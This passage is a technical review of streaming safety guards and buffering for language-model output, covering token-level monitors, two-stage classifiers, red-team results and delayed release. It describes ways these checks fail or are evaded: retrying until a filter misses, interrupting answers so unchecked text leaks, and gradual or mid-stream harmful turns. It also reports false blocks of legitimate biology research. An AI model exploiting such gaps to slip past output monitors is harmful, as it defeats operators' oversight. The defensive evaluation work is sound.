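Most of the shortfall came from the detector's scores, which used less than a quarter of the evidence in the measurements. Harmful text may be easier to recognise than a false statement, so the delays don't apply directly to harmful text. The theory also assumes a clean switch between two stable patterns. An answer that becomes harmful through a series of innocent-looking sentences has no such switch, and a user who influences the wording can change the pattern the detector relies on.

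### Labels for individual tokens

One way to prepare a classifier for fragments is to train it on answers in which the harmful words are labelled. Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 prompts and answers, to train their Streaming Content Monitor. To label the words, they first tried comparing a safety-trained model with an uncensored one, and then asking a strong model to point out harmful words. Neither method gave sensible labels when they checked by hand. They settled on a cruder method. A language model labelled each sentence, and they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. A harmless noun therefore gets a harmful label if it appears in a harmful sentence.

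During training, one part of the monitor scores each token and another scores the whole answer. Training also penalises the monitor if it labels an answer harmful without finding a harmful token in it. This teaches the token scorer something about whether an unfinished answer will turn out to be harmful. Only the token scorer runs after training.

The monitor achieved a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers) above 0.95 after seeing, on average, the first 18% of an answer's tokens. Li and colleagues describe this performance as comparable to checking complete answers. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so a user would already have about 75 words at the 18% point if the service sent text immediately.

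The prompts also made early detection easier. Nearly all the harmful answers in FineHarm were replies to harmful prompts, and the monitor reads the prompt. A rule that ignored the answers and gave each one the same label as its prompt would have a macro F1 of 0.78 on the full collection. Many of the harmless replies to harmful prompts are presumably refusals, which are easy to recognise from the first few words. The monitor clearly learned more than this, but a harder test is an answer that follows a harmless prompt and turns harmful halfway through. FineHarm has only 160 harmful answers to such prompts.

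The monitor also did worse on other data. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested it on eight datasets in *PGuard*. Its F1 for harmful answers was 0.973 on FineHarm but averaged 0.782 overall and fell to 0.590 on XSTest, which includes harmless answers that sound dangerous. The monitor also stopped 9% of ordinary answers from a dataset of real chats.

Qwen3Guard-Stream judges each token as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its training data mark where an answer first becomes unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues object that these labels are expensive and depend on how a particular model divides text into tokens, so developers can't easily reuse them for another model.

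### Forecasting where an answer will go

Kavumba and colleagues trained a guard, StreamGuard, to estimate how harmful an answer is likely to become. For each partial answer to an unsafe prompt, four models each wrote four continuations. A classifier for complete answers scored all 16, and the average score was the training target. If 12 continuations were clearly harmful and four clearly harmless, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target because most continuations are harmless, while one that introduces instructions for a bomb gets a high target before any instructions appear.

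StreamGuard achieved an average F1 of 81.9 on six collections of complete answers, which it read one token at a time. The version of Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size scored 80.4. The best rival, a smaller Qwen3Guard-Stream, scored 81.0, less than one point below StreamGuard.

The researchers also measured alarm timing on the 813 unsafe answers that Zibakhsh and colleagues used. An alarm was on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence and late if it came after that. An answer that never triggered an alarm counted as a miss.

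| Guard | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, same size | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. Kavumba and colleagues count a detection as on time if it comes by the end of the unsafe sentence, because the collection marks unsafe sentences, not tokens, and a sentence often begins with harmless words. A guard can therefore count as on time even if the user has already received the whole unsafe sentence. The unsafe sentence was the first in 91% of the answers, so the test also provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful later.

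The paper gives StreamGuard an F1 of 97.5 on this collection, which is less impressive than it sounds because all 813 answers are unsafe. A guard can't raise a false alarm on them, so its precision is automatically 100% and its F1 depends only on its recall, which was 95.1% for StreamGuard. On harmless answers that sound dangerous, both guards raised false alarms about equally often, in 4.5% and 4.6% of cases.

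Wang and colleagues use forecasting to check the alarms of a fast guard. When the guard flags a token, a second component predicts the rest of the answer and reasons about it. The service stops the answer only if the second component confirms the alarm. In tests with GPT-4o, the system wrongly blocked 7.2% of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 28.7% without the second check. Attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time with the second check and 12.0% without it.

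That is a good trade if the service holds the suspicious text until the second check finishes. But in the published design, the model keeps writing its answer during that check, which can itself generate up to 1,024 tokens. If the service also keeps sending the answer, the second check stops fewer harmless answers but lets the user see more of the harmful ones.

### Signals inside a model

A language model processes text through many layers of numerical values, some of which reflect whether the content is dangerous. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these values to adapt a classifier for complete answers to streaming, without any labels for individual tokens. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method compares how strongly each feature responds to safe and unsafe conversations and keeps the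 features that best distinguish them, typically 32. As an answer arrives, the guard adds up the values of those features for each token and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

The researchers report that NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on harmful answers, 7.3 points above the best streaming rival. Nearly all of that lead comes from one of the three datasets, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and no streaming rival scored above 63.7. It trailed by more than three points on another dataset and was nearly level on the third.

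To test when classifiers raise alarms, Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers. NExT-Guard's alarms tended to come near that token, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor often raised alarms before it. Fang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to overreaction to keywords. The sample included only answers whose harmful part was easy to locate, so the test does not cover answers that become harmful gradually.

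StreamGuard is designed to raise alarms early. All 300 answers eventually became harmful, so stopping them sooner exposed less text. Early alarms are a problem only if the classifier also stops harmless answers, which a test on harmful answers can't show. When Lin and colleagues tested harmless answers on sensitive subjects, Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 0.45%, which doesn't support the idea that its early alarms reflect a tendency to flag harmless answers. NExT-Guard wrongly flagged 44%, but that figure may overstate its error rate, because the researchers had to choose its settings themselves and ran it on a general-purpose model instead of a safety classifier.

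Lin and colleagues built PGuard, which reads the internal values of the model writing the answer. It learns which layers to rely on for each token, and two of its three versions also keep a running memory of earlier tokens. It reduced the server's throughput by at most 2.3% on a model with 122 billion parameters. The best version had an average F1 of 0.860 on harmful answers, compared with 0.830 for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

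Of the unsafe answers PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. This figure excludes the answers it missed. It also doesn't measure the delay from the start of the harm, since 10% of an answer may be 20 tokens or 200. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that leaves little trace in the model's internal values could escape detection, and that they used only fixed sets of attacks.

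### Checking by the sentence

Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard, their sentence-by-sentence guard, first on complete conversations and then on ones cut off at different sentences, with extra examples from around the point where harm began.

Across five collections, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences and flagged 7.4% of harmless answers at some point. On one collection it caught 98% of harmful answers within two sentences but stopped 15% of harmless ones, while on another it caught 84% and stopped 8%.

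The measure counts sentences from the start of the answer. If an answer turns harmful in its fifth sentence and the guard flags it there, the guard has caught the harm as soon as it appeared, but the answer doesn't count as caught within two sentences. An alarm on the second sentence counts as a success even if the first was already harmful and has reached the user.

### A cheap screen with an expensive second check

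An operator can run a much better classifier if that classifier reads only a small share of the traffic. Anthropic uses this approach to protect its models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its Constitutional Classifiers learn from artificial examples that follow a written set of rules, the "constitution". The 2025 version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Testers found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the answer together with the prompt.

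Their final system has two stages:

1. A **probe**, a very simple classifier that reads the writing model's internal values, scores the whole conversation as it grows. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token can't trigger it.
2. If the score is high enough, a fine-tuned language model reads the exchange. The system combines both scores and decides whether to refuse.

The training method also accounts for harmful and harmless answers that begin the same way. It gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the probe can classify a harmless opening as harmless even if the answer later becomes dangerous.

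Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. That is far below the false-alarm rates in most of the academic tests, although the system covers only one narrow group of subjects. The original version had refused 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of it refused 0.073%, so the recent improvement is smaller than the comparison with the original suggests. The reduction in computing was larger, as the new system needs 3.5% as much as the rebuilt one.

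Testers also tried to break the newer system, making an estimated 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system. Nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is better evidence than a fixed set of old attacks can give, because the testers could learn from their failures. But the lower rate of discoveries could be due to chance. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about one time in nine.

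In a separate comparison of classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer. They note that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. An attack counts as fully blocked even if the classifier stops the answer only in its last paragraph, when the user may already have everything before it.

### Counting what viewers were shown

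Some video generators now stream as chat services do, sending each short chunk as soon as it is ready. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (November 2026), Cao, Ding and colleagues directly measured exposure, which they defined as the number of harmful frames that viewers see before the guard acts. They tested several defences on the same 599 streams of 81 frames each.

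| Defence | Harmful frames shown, on average | Unsafe streams with none shown | Harmless streams interrupted | Frames checked per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 21.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Image classifier at 16 frames a second | 9.36 | 74.3% | 1.3% | 80.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 89.6% | 1.8% | 80.1 |
| Cheap screen, then video model | 2.35 | 81.0% | 0.4% | 5.3 |

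The video runs at 16 frames a second, so a viewer saw almost three seconds of harmful material without the two-stage guard and about 0.15 seconds with it. A lightweight screen reads the generator's internal values before a chunk becomes visible. If the chunk looks suspicious, the service holds it while the video model checks it. When the researchers ran about the same number of checks on random chunks, viewers saw 37.20 harmful frames, so most of the benefit came from the screen's choice of chunks.

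Cao and colleagues also tested the CUSUM rule. When the video model confirmed each alarm, CUSUM did no better than judging each chunk separately. When the screen stopped streams without that confirmation and could interrupt only 1% of harmless ones, CUSUM reduced exposure from 18.82 frames to 11.61. Accumulating evidence seems to help most when false alarms do more harm.

Software labelled which frames were harmful, relying partly on the same video model that served as a defence. To check the labels, 50 people judged 790 chunks without seeing them. They judged 96.1% of the chunks that the software had labelled harmful to be harmful or arguably harmful, and the software had found 82.8% of all such chunks. On 70 streams that people judged in full, the two-stage guard let through 3.1 harmful frames, compared with 48.6 for the undefended generator. Both figures were close to the main results.

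The guard was weaker when a user changed the request partway through a stream. In those cases, it let through 6.63 harmful frames, compared with 1.48 when the video model checked every chunk. All the generators in the study belong to one family, so the figures may not apply to other families. A text benchmark could similarly count the policy-breaking characters sent, although a frame isn't equivalent to a word or a sentence.

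### Why a good score doesn't limit exposure

Most of the text benchmarks only simulate streaming. Researchers feed a finished answer to the guard one token at a time, which leaves out the time the check takes and the time the stop signal takes to reach the server. A guard's detection delay is only the first term in the exposure formula for unbuffered text. At fifty tokens a second, a guard with a seven-token delay would let through 35 tokens beyond those seven if checking and stopping took 0.7 seconds.

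Even scores on collections with the same name can differ widely. Fang and colleagues report an F1 of 63 on SafeRLHF for the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard, while Lin and colleagues report 91. The two teams probably used different parts of the collection or treated borderline answers differently. Given this 28-point gap, a lead of one or two points between rival guards seems unimportant unless the same team tested both under the same conditions.

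The recorded answers also can't adapt to the guard. A recipient can ask again and keep the best result, while a benchmark measures the average over single attempts. If a guard missed 4.9% of harmful answers and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts would be 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a guard that catches one answer will often catch a similar one. But Cao and colleagues found that repeating the same request raised exposure from 2.53 harmful frames to 8.28 with the two-stage guard, and from 0.91 to 2.34 when the video model checked every chunk.

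Ablove and colleagues found the same weakness in the commercial Chinese chatbots they tested, whose output filters often blocked the answer to a question in one run but not in another.

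## Server-side buffering and delayed release

Server-side buffering holds back the newest part of an answer until the classifier has checked it, and delayed release holds back the whole answer. Both make the user wait, and neither corrects the classifier's mistakes.

### How a rolling buffer works

A rolling buffer repeats the same steps until the answer ends:

1. The model writes more text, and the service adds it to the buffer.
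2. Once a batch of new text is complete, the classifier checks it together with the earlier text.
3. If the check passes, the service releases the oldest checked text and keeps the newest.
4. If the check fails, the service discards everything in the buffer and ends the answer.

The service has to hold back some text that has already passed a check, because a violation may have begun there without being recognisable yet. In the hypothetical example from the exposure calculation, an unbuffered service could expose up to 560 characters, so the buffer needs room for 560: 150 that the classifier needs to recognise a violation, 200 in the next batch, and 210 that the model generates during a 0.7-second check.

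Suppose a violation starts at character 252. The second check covers the first 400 characters, which include only 149 characters of the violation, one fewer than the check needs to recognise it.

| Time | Model has written | Latest result | User has | Buffer holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 seconds | 410 characters | The first 200 pass | 50 | 360 |
| 2.03 seconds | 610 characters | The first 400 pass | 250 | 360 |
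| 2.70 seconds | 810 characters | The first 600 fail | 250 | 560, which the service discards |

The user receives 250 harmless characters and none of the violation. At 300 characters a second, the model takes about 1.9 seconds to write 560 characters, so no character waits longer than that. The first words appear after about 1.4 seconds. If the model wrote 600 characters a second, the buffer would have to hold 770 characters, but the longest wait would fall to 1.3 seconds.

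A simpler service could release every character after a fixed 1.9 seconds without waiting for a check's result. This works only while the checks run on time. If a check took 2 seconds instead of 0.7, up to 390 characters of the violation could reach the reader before it finished. A service that releases text only after it passes the check would make the reader wait instead.

The wait can be short if the guard is fast. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay for SentGuard by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, allowing 36 milliseconds for each check. Pausing the model during every check would add 576 milliseconds to the answer. If the model wrote the next chunk during each check, the added delay would be only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model finished chunks faster than the guard could check them, and the delay rose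 to 102.5 milliseconds.

A single check on the finished answer would also add 36 milliseconds. But at fifty tokens a second, the reader would wait 3.2 seconds for any text to appear, compared with about a quarter of a second when SentGuard releases the answer in chunks. The estimate includes only the guard's computing time. Microsoft's filter, which took more than a second per call over a network, would need a much larger buffer.

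### What a buffer cannot catch

Holding text for longer does not help if the classifier misses a violation, because the buffer then releases the text as usual. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in a deliberately difficult test, the company's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk conversations about biology and 80.6% of those about cybersecurity.

A buffer can also be too short to catch a violation that only becomes recognisable much later in the answer. Suppose an answer recommends a normal adult dose of a medicine and mentions 2,000 characters later that the patient is a baby. To keep that dose from the reader, the service in the example would have to hold back 2,410 characters, a delay of about 8 seconds. The operator can't know in advance how large a buffer the next such answer will require.

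Frost shows that the same problem arises with fixed text patterns. No matter how much text a guard carries over from one piece to the next, a pattern can span more. Frost's monitor solves this by tracking how much of each pattern has matched, without storing the text itself, so it can withhold the piece that completes the pattern. That is enough if the earlier pieces are harmless on their own, but it wouldn't take back the dose, which would already have been released.

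Only delayed release lets the classifier judge the whole answer before the reader sees any of it. Wang and colleagues note that guards without the full context often block sensitive but harmless text and miss harm that an answer only implies. Judging the whole answer can reduce both mistakes, but it gives up the speed of streaming, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out. In the invented example, an answer of 3,000 characters would appear after 10.7 seconds, and the classifier could still misjudge it.

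### Rewriting text that nobody has seen

A service can also correct text in the buffer instead of ending the answer. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hides the latest 40 tokens from the user. After every 20 new tokens, a guard checks the entire answer so far. If it finds a problem, the system deletes the hidden tokens, returns the model to its state before it wrote them, and has it write a replacement. The system can make up to five corrections.

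The researchers compared several ways of writing the replacement and recommend having the model criticise its own answer, starting with an apology. The system puts this criticism in the buffer, where it steers the rest of the answer. They describe the process as invisible to the user, but the user would see an apology for text that never appeared on the screen.

The table gives results for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a public set of safety-related questions. A separate classifier labeled each answer as harmful or not. The quality score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the answer to one from GPT-4o itself. "Steering" means making the model's word choices less like an unsafe model's.

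| Method | Harmful answers | Quality score | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer, strongest steering throughout | 6.55% | 0.01 | Not reported |
| Buffer, ordinary second attempt | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66 tokens |
| Buffer, strongest steering in replacements only | 4.57% | 49.63 | 58 tokens |
| Buffer, self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57 tokens |

Without any intervention, 12.28% of answers were harmful. Steering the whole answer nearly halved that rate but made the answers almost useless. The buffer let the system intervene only where the guard had found a problem, which preserved most of the quality. A 57-token wait, including the initial 40-token delay, takes about 1.1 seconds at 50 tokens a second, not counting the guard's own running time.

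Hu, Huang and colleagues report that a larger buffer reduced harmful answers to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens, while with a small buffer and extra attempts the rate levelled off at about 4.5%. Answer quality fell as the wait grew. The 120-token average is hard to reconcile with the largest buffer they list, which is 60 tokens with one replacement, because the average could reach 120 only if the system rewrote part of every answer.

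A faster version corrects an answer once and then stops checking it. In tests with the strongest steering, it reduced the average wait from 58 tokens to 40 and harmful answers from 4.57% to 3.54%, although the quality score fell to 45.41. No guard reads the text after the correction, so the service then depends entirely on the steering.

CARE's 40-token buffer is also small. With checks every 20 tokens, it can hold back only violations that the guard can recognise within about 20 tokens. The system can't rewrite text that has left the buffer, because the user already has it.

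### Blocking or rewriting a finished answer

A service that holds the whole answer before releasing it can replace all of it. In the July 2026 study of where to place moderation, Hu, Park and colleagues compared replacement with blocking. Their "usefulness" score is the share of conversations that end with the user seeing a relevant, harmless reply. People labelled all the results in this table, which come from the 1,250 conversations written for the study.

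| Arrangement | Usefulness | Harmful exposure | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Check the prompt | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% |
| Check the answer | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% |
| Check both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% |
| Check the answer and rewrite it if flagged | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% |

One recommendation is that operators first decide how much harmful exposure they can accept, then choose the most useful arrangement within that limit. An operator with a limit of 1% would have to check both the prompt and the answer, and doing so blocked more than half of these conversations. No arrangement reduced harmful exposure below 0.96%.

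The model gave 46 harmful answers, and the answer filter missed 30 of them. The filter blocked 120 answers, 104 of them harmless. Only 26 of the 120 blocked answers followed a harmless prompt, so most of the 104 were probably refusals or careful answers to harmful prompts.

Rewriting recovered nearly all of these conversations. Small classifiers decided whether to rewrite the answer or write a more specific refusal, and a small language model then produced the text. The filter checked each of the 120 replacements once and let 117 through. People judged all 117 safe and relevant. Harmful exposure stayed at 2.40% because the system rewrites only flagged answers, and the filter had not flagged the other 30 harmful ones.

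Choosing the type of reply and writing it took 0.47 seconds on average. When a large language model made the choice instead of the small classifiers, this took 13.8 seconds. These times do not include writing or checking the original answer, or checking the replacement. Hu, Park and colleagues did not measure the user's total wait.

Some rewrites removed useful information along with the harmful text. In a review of 109 examples, the researchers found answers on topics close to self-harm that had lost crisis line details. A score for harm and relevance can fail to reflect this loss because the shorter answer is still safe and on topic.

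The ranking was the same on 5,654 prompts from a public collection, with a different filter and AI graders. Checking only the answer gave usefulness of 92.55%, harmful exposure of 0.62% and a block rate of 4.07%. Rewriting raised usefulness to 95.99%, lowered the block rate to 0.50% and left harmful exposure unchanged. Checking both the prompt and the answer reduced harmful exposure to 0.19% but blocked 14.04% of conversations.

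The differences are much smaller in everyday use. Microsoft replayed 150,454 prompts from two days of real traffic. Checking both the prompt and the answer blocked 0.149% of them, compared with 0.114% for checking the answer alone. An automatic grader judged about 0.08% of the displayed answers harmful in both cases. The main benchmark contained many harmful prompts by design, so its block rates are not a good estimate of those in everyday use.

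With asynchronous filtering, users could also have received some or all of the 16 harmful answers that the filter caught in the main benchmark.

### How OpenAI delays some answers

OpenAI delays streaming for selected users, which its developer guide describes as a mild first response to someone who may be breaking its policies. It runs extra checks before streaming begins, and if they fail, the request stops and "no tokens show up". OpenAI doesn't specify whether the checks read the finished answer or only the request, which greatly affects how long users wait.

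Developers can give each user an anonymous identifier. OpenAI can then delay or block one person instead of cutting off the developer's whole organisation.

The content of an answer can also trigger a delay. On the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, classifiers read the model's internal values in higher-risk uses. If these values suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the service pauses the stream while a separate system checks the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. According to the system card, classifiers first screen all conversations by topic, and a slower reasoning model examines those that touch on biology or cybersecurity.

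Pausing a stream protects less than delaying its release, because the user keeps any text sent before the pause. That text may be harmless if the classifier reacts early enough. But the card's detection scores measure how often the system flags dangerous content, not how much of it the user receives first.

OpenAI's current help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, says that an extra check may run before ChatGPT, the API or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) returns a response. If the answer is safe, it continues. Otherwise, the product may not show it. The page adds that a notice about an additional check doesn't mean OpenAI has found a violation.

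In an earlier version of the page, written before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that many risky requests in a short time could lead to temporary checks on everything a user asked Sol or Terra, including unrelated questions. Users could retry with the faster, less capable Luna model, which did not use the extra checks. The current page leaves out these details, so they may have changed.

The rules differ for API models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns customers with zero-data-retention agreements, whose content the company does not keep, that an error may arrive mid-stream if a request looks suspicious. The error might come before any of the answer, because a stream can contain status messages as well as text. OpenAI doesn't specify how much text can precede the error.

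Developers therefore can't assume that every OpenAI check prevents partial answers. If they need that guarantee, they have to hold the text on their own servers until the request finishes without an error.

### Keeping unchecked text from leaving another way

A buffer works only if nothing can bypass it. The most obvious risk is an interruption. Knostic reported that interrupting an answer could stop its check and leave the user with the text. When a user cancels or the connection drops, a buffered service should discard the text it is holding rather than send it unchecked.

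If a user cancels a response, the check should still finish, as in an unbuffered service. Otherwise, a safeguard that depends on a user's history, such as OpenAI's delayed streaming, could miss people who cancel before it does.

An answer that ends normally needs a final check too, because its last piece is usually shorter than a full batch. Frost's software records how much of the text the guard has checked. If another part of the program has added unchecked text, the guard scans the answer again at the end.

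Checks should also fail closed, so that a crash, a timeout or an unreadable result blocks release. Frost offers a mode that runs two versions of the monitor side by side and stops the answer if their results differ. It logs the rule and position where they differ but not the text, so the log doesn't hold another copy of the forbidden material.

Under this rule, a broken classifier also stops the chat service. An operator can prepare for this with a backup classifier.

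The actions of AI agents need the same control. Hu, Park and colleagues warn that a check on an agent's response may come after the agent has acted. A service can discard an unsent message to the user, but it can't recall an email the agent has sent to someone else. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to review every proposed action before it runs, ask a person to approve ambiguous ones, and stop if the review is unavailable.

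Buffering is less of a burden for actions than for text. An agent can't run a command until it is complete, so checking the whole command delays it only by the length of the check. Buffering a whole text answer, by contrast, keeps the reader from starting on the first sentence while the rest is generated.

The same restriction has to cover everything else the server sends. Several of the Chinese chatbots tested in 2025 sent their search links to the browser before blocking the answer. A buffer that held only the answer would not have stopped those links.

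### Waiting, cost and false blocks

The usual objection to buffering is that it makes users wait. A rolling buffer often adds only a modest delay, and Microsoft and Amazon both buffer streamed answers by default. Using delayed release for every answer is much harder to justify, because the wait grows with the answer's length.

Delayed release needs only one check per answer, while SentGuard made 16 for an average answer. Checking during the answer can save computation by stopping harmful answers early. Yu and colleagues found that this saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer across five test collections. But if one answer in 1,000 were unsafe, a service would run about 15,000 extra checks per 1,000 answers to save at most about 451 tokens.

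The time and compute those checks need depend on the guard. Frost's text-pattern monitor took about 30 milliseconds in total to read 16,384 characters in pieces of 64. A large model that reasons about each answer needs far more. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that monitoring all use of the model with tools came "with significant compute cost". That system looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than forbidden content, but running a second model to check content would add the same kind of overhead.

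False blocks affect people with legitimate work. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and admits that they can get in the way of harmless users. On the company's forum, one user complained in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* of blocks on ordinary tasks such as debugging code and summarising results. Another wrote in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that the limits affected half of their work.

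Two complaints aren't enough to tell how common the problem is. Some of the blocks may be deliberate, because OpenAI reserves certain help with biology for approved organisations. Buffering doesn't cause false blocks, since the same classifier would stop the same answers without a buffer, only later. It can reduce them by giving the service time to run a second check or rewrite the answer before the user sees anything.

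The main reply to all three objections is that a service can reserve strict holding for high-risk requests. In Anthropic's test on real traffic, a first classifier that used little compute passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. If a service delayed only that share of its answers by the 10.7 seconds in the invented example, the average added wait would be about 0.6 seconds, and most users would notice no delay.

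This saving depends on the service recognising which requests are risky. If the first classifier misses one, the answer goes out with less protection. A user's history is also an incomplete guide, because new accounts have no history.

OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need help with many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one safeguard. Even after such a miss, delaying the user's later answers could disrupt the project. This argument for accepting some misses doesn't work for a reply that encourages suicide or reveals a colleague's salary, because one answer is enough to do the harm.

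For those risks, an operator can decide whether to hold answers based on where the assistant is used, instead of waiting for a suspicious request. For example, a workplace assistant could hold every answer that draws on confidential files and stream the rest through a short buffer.
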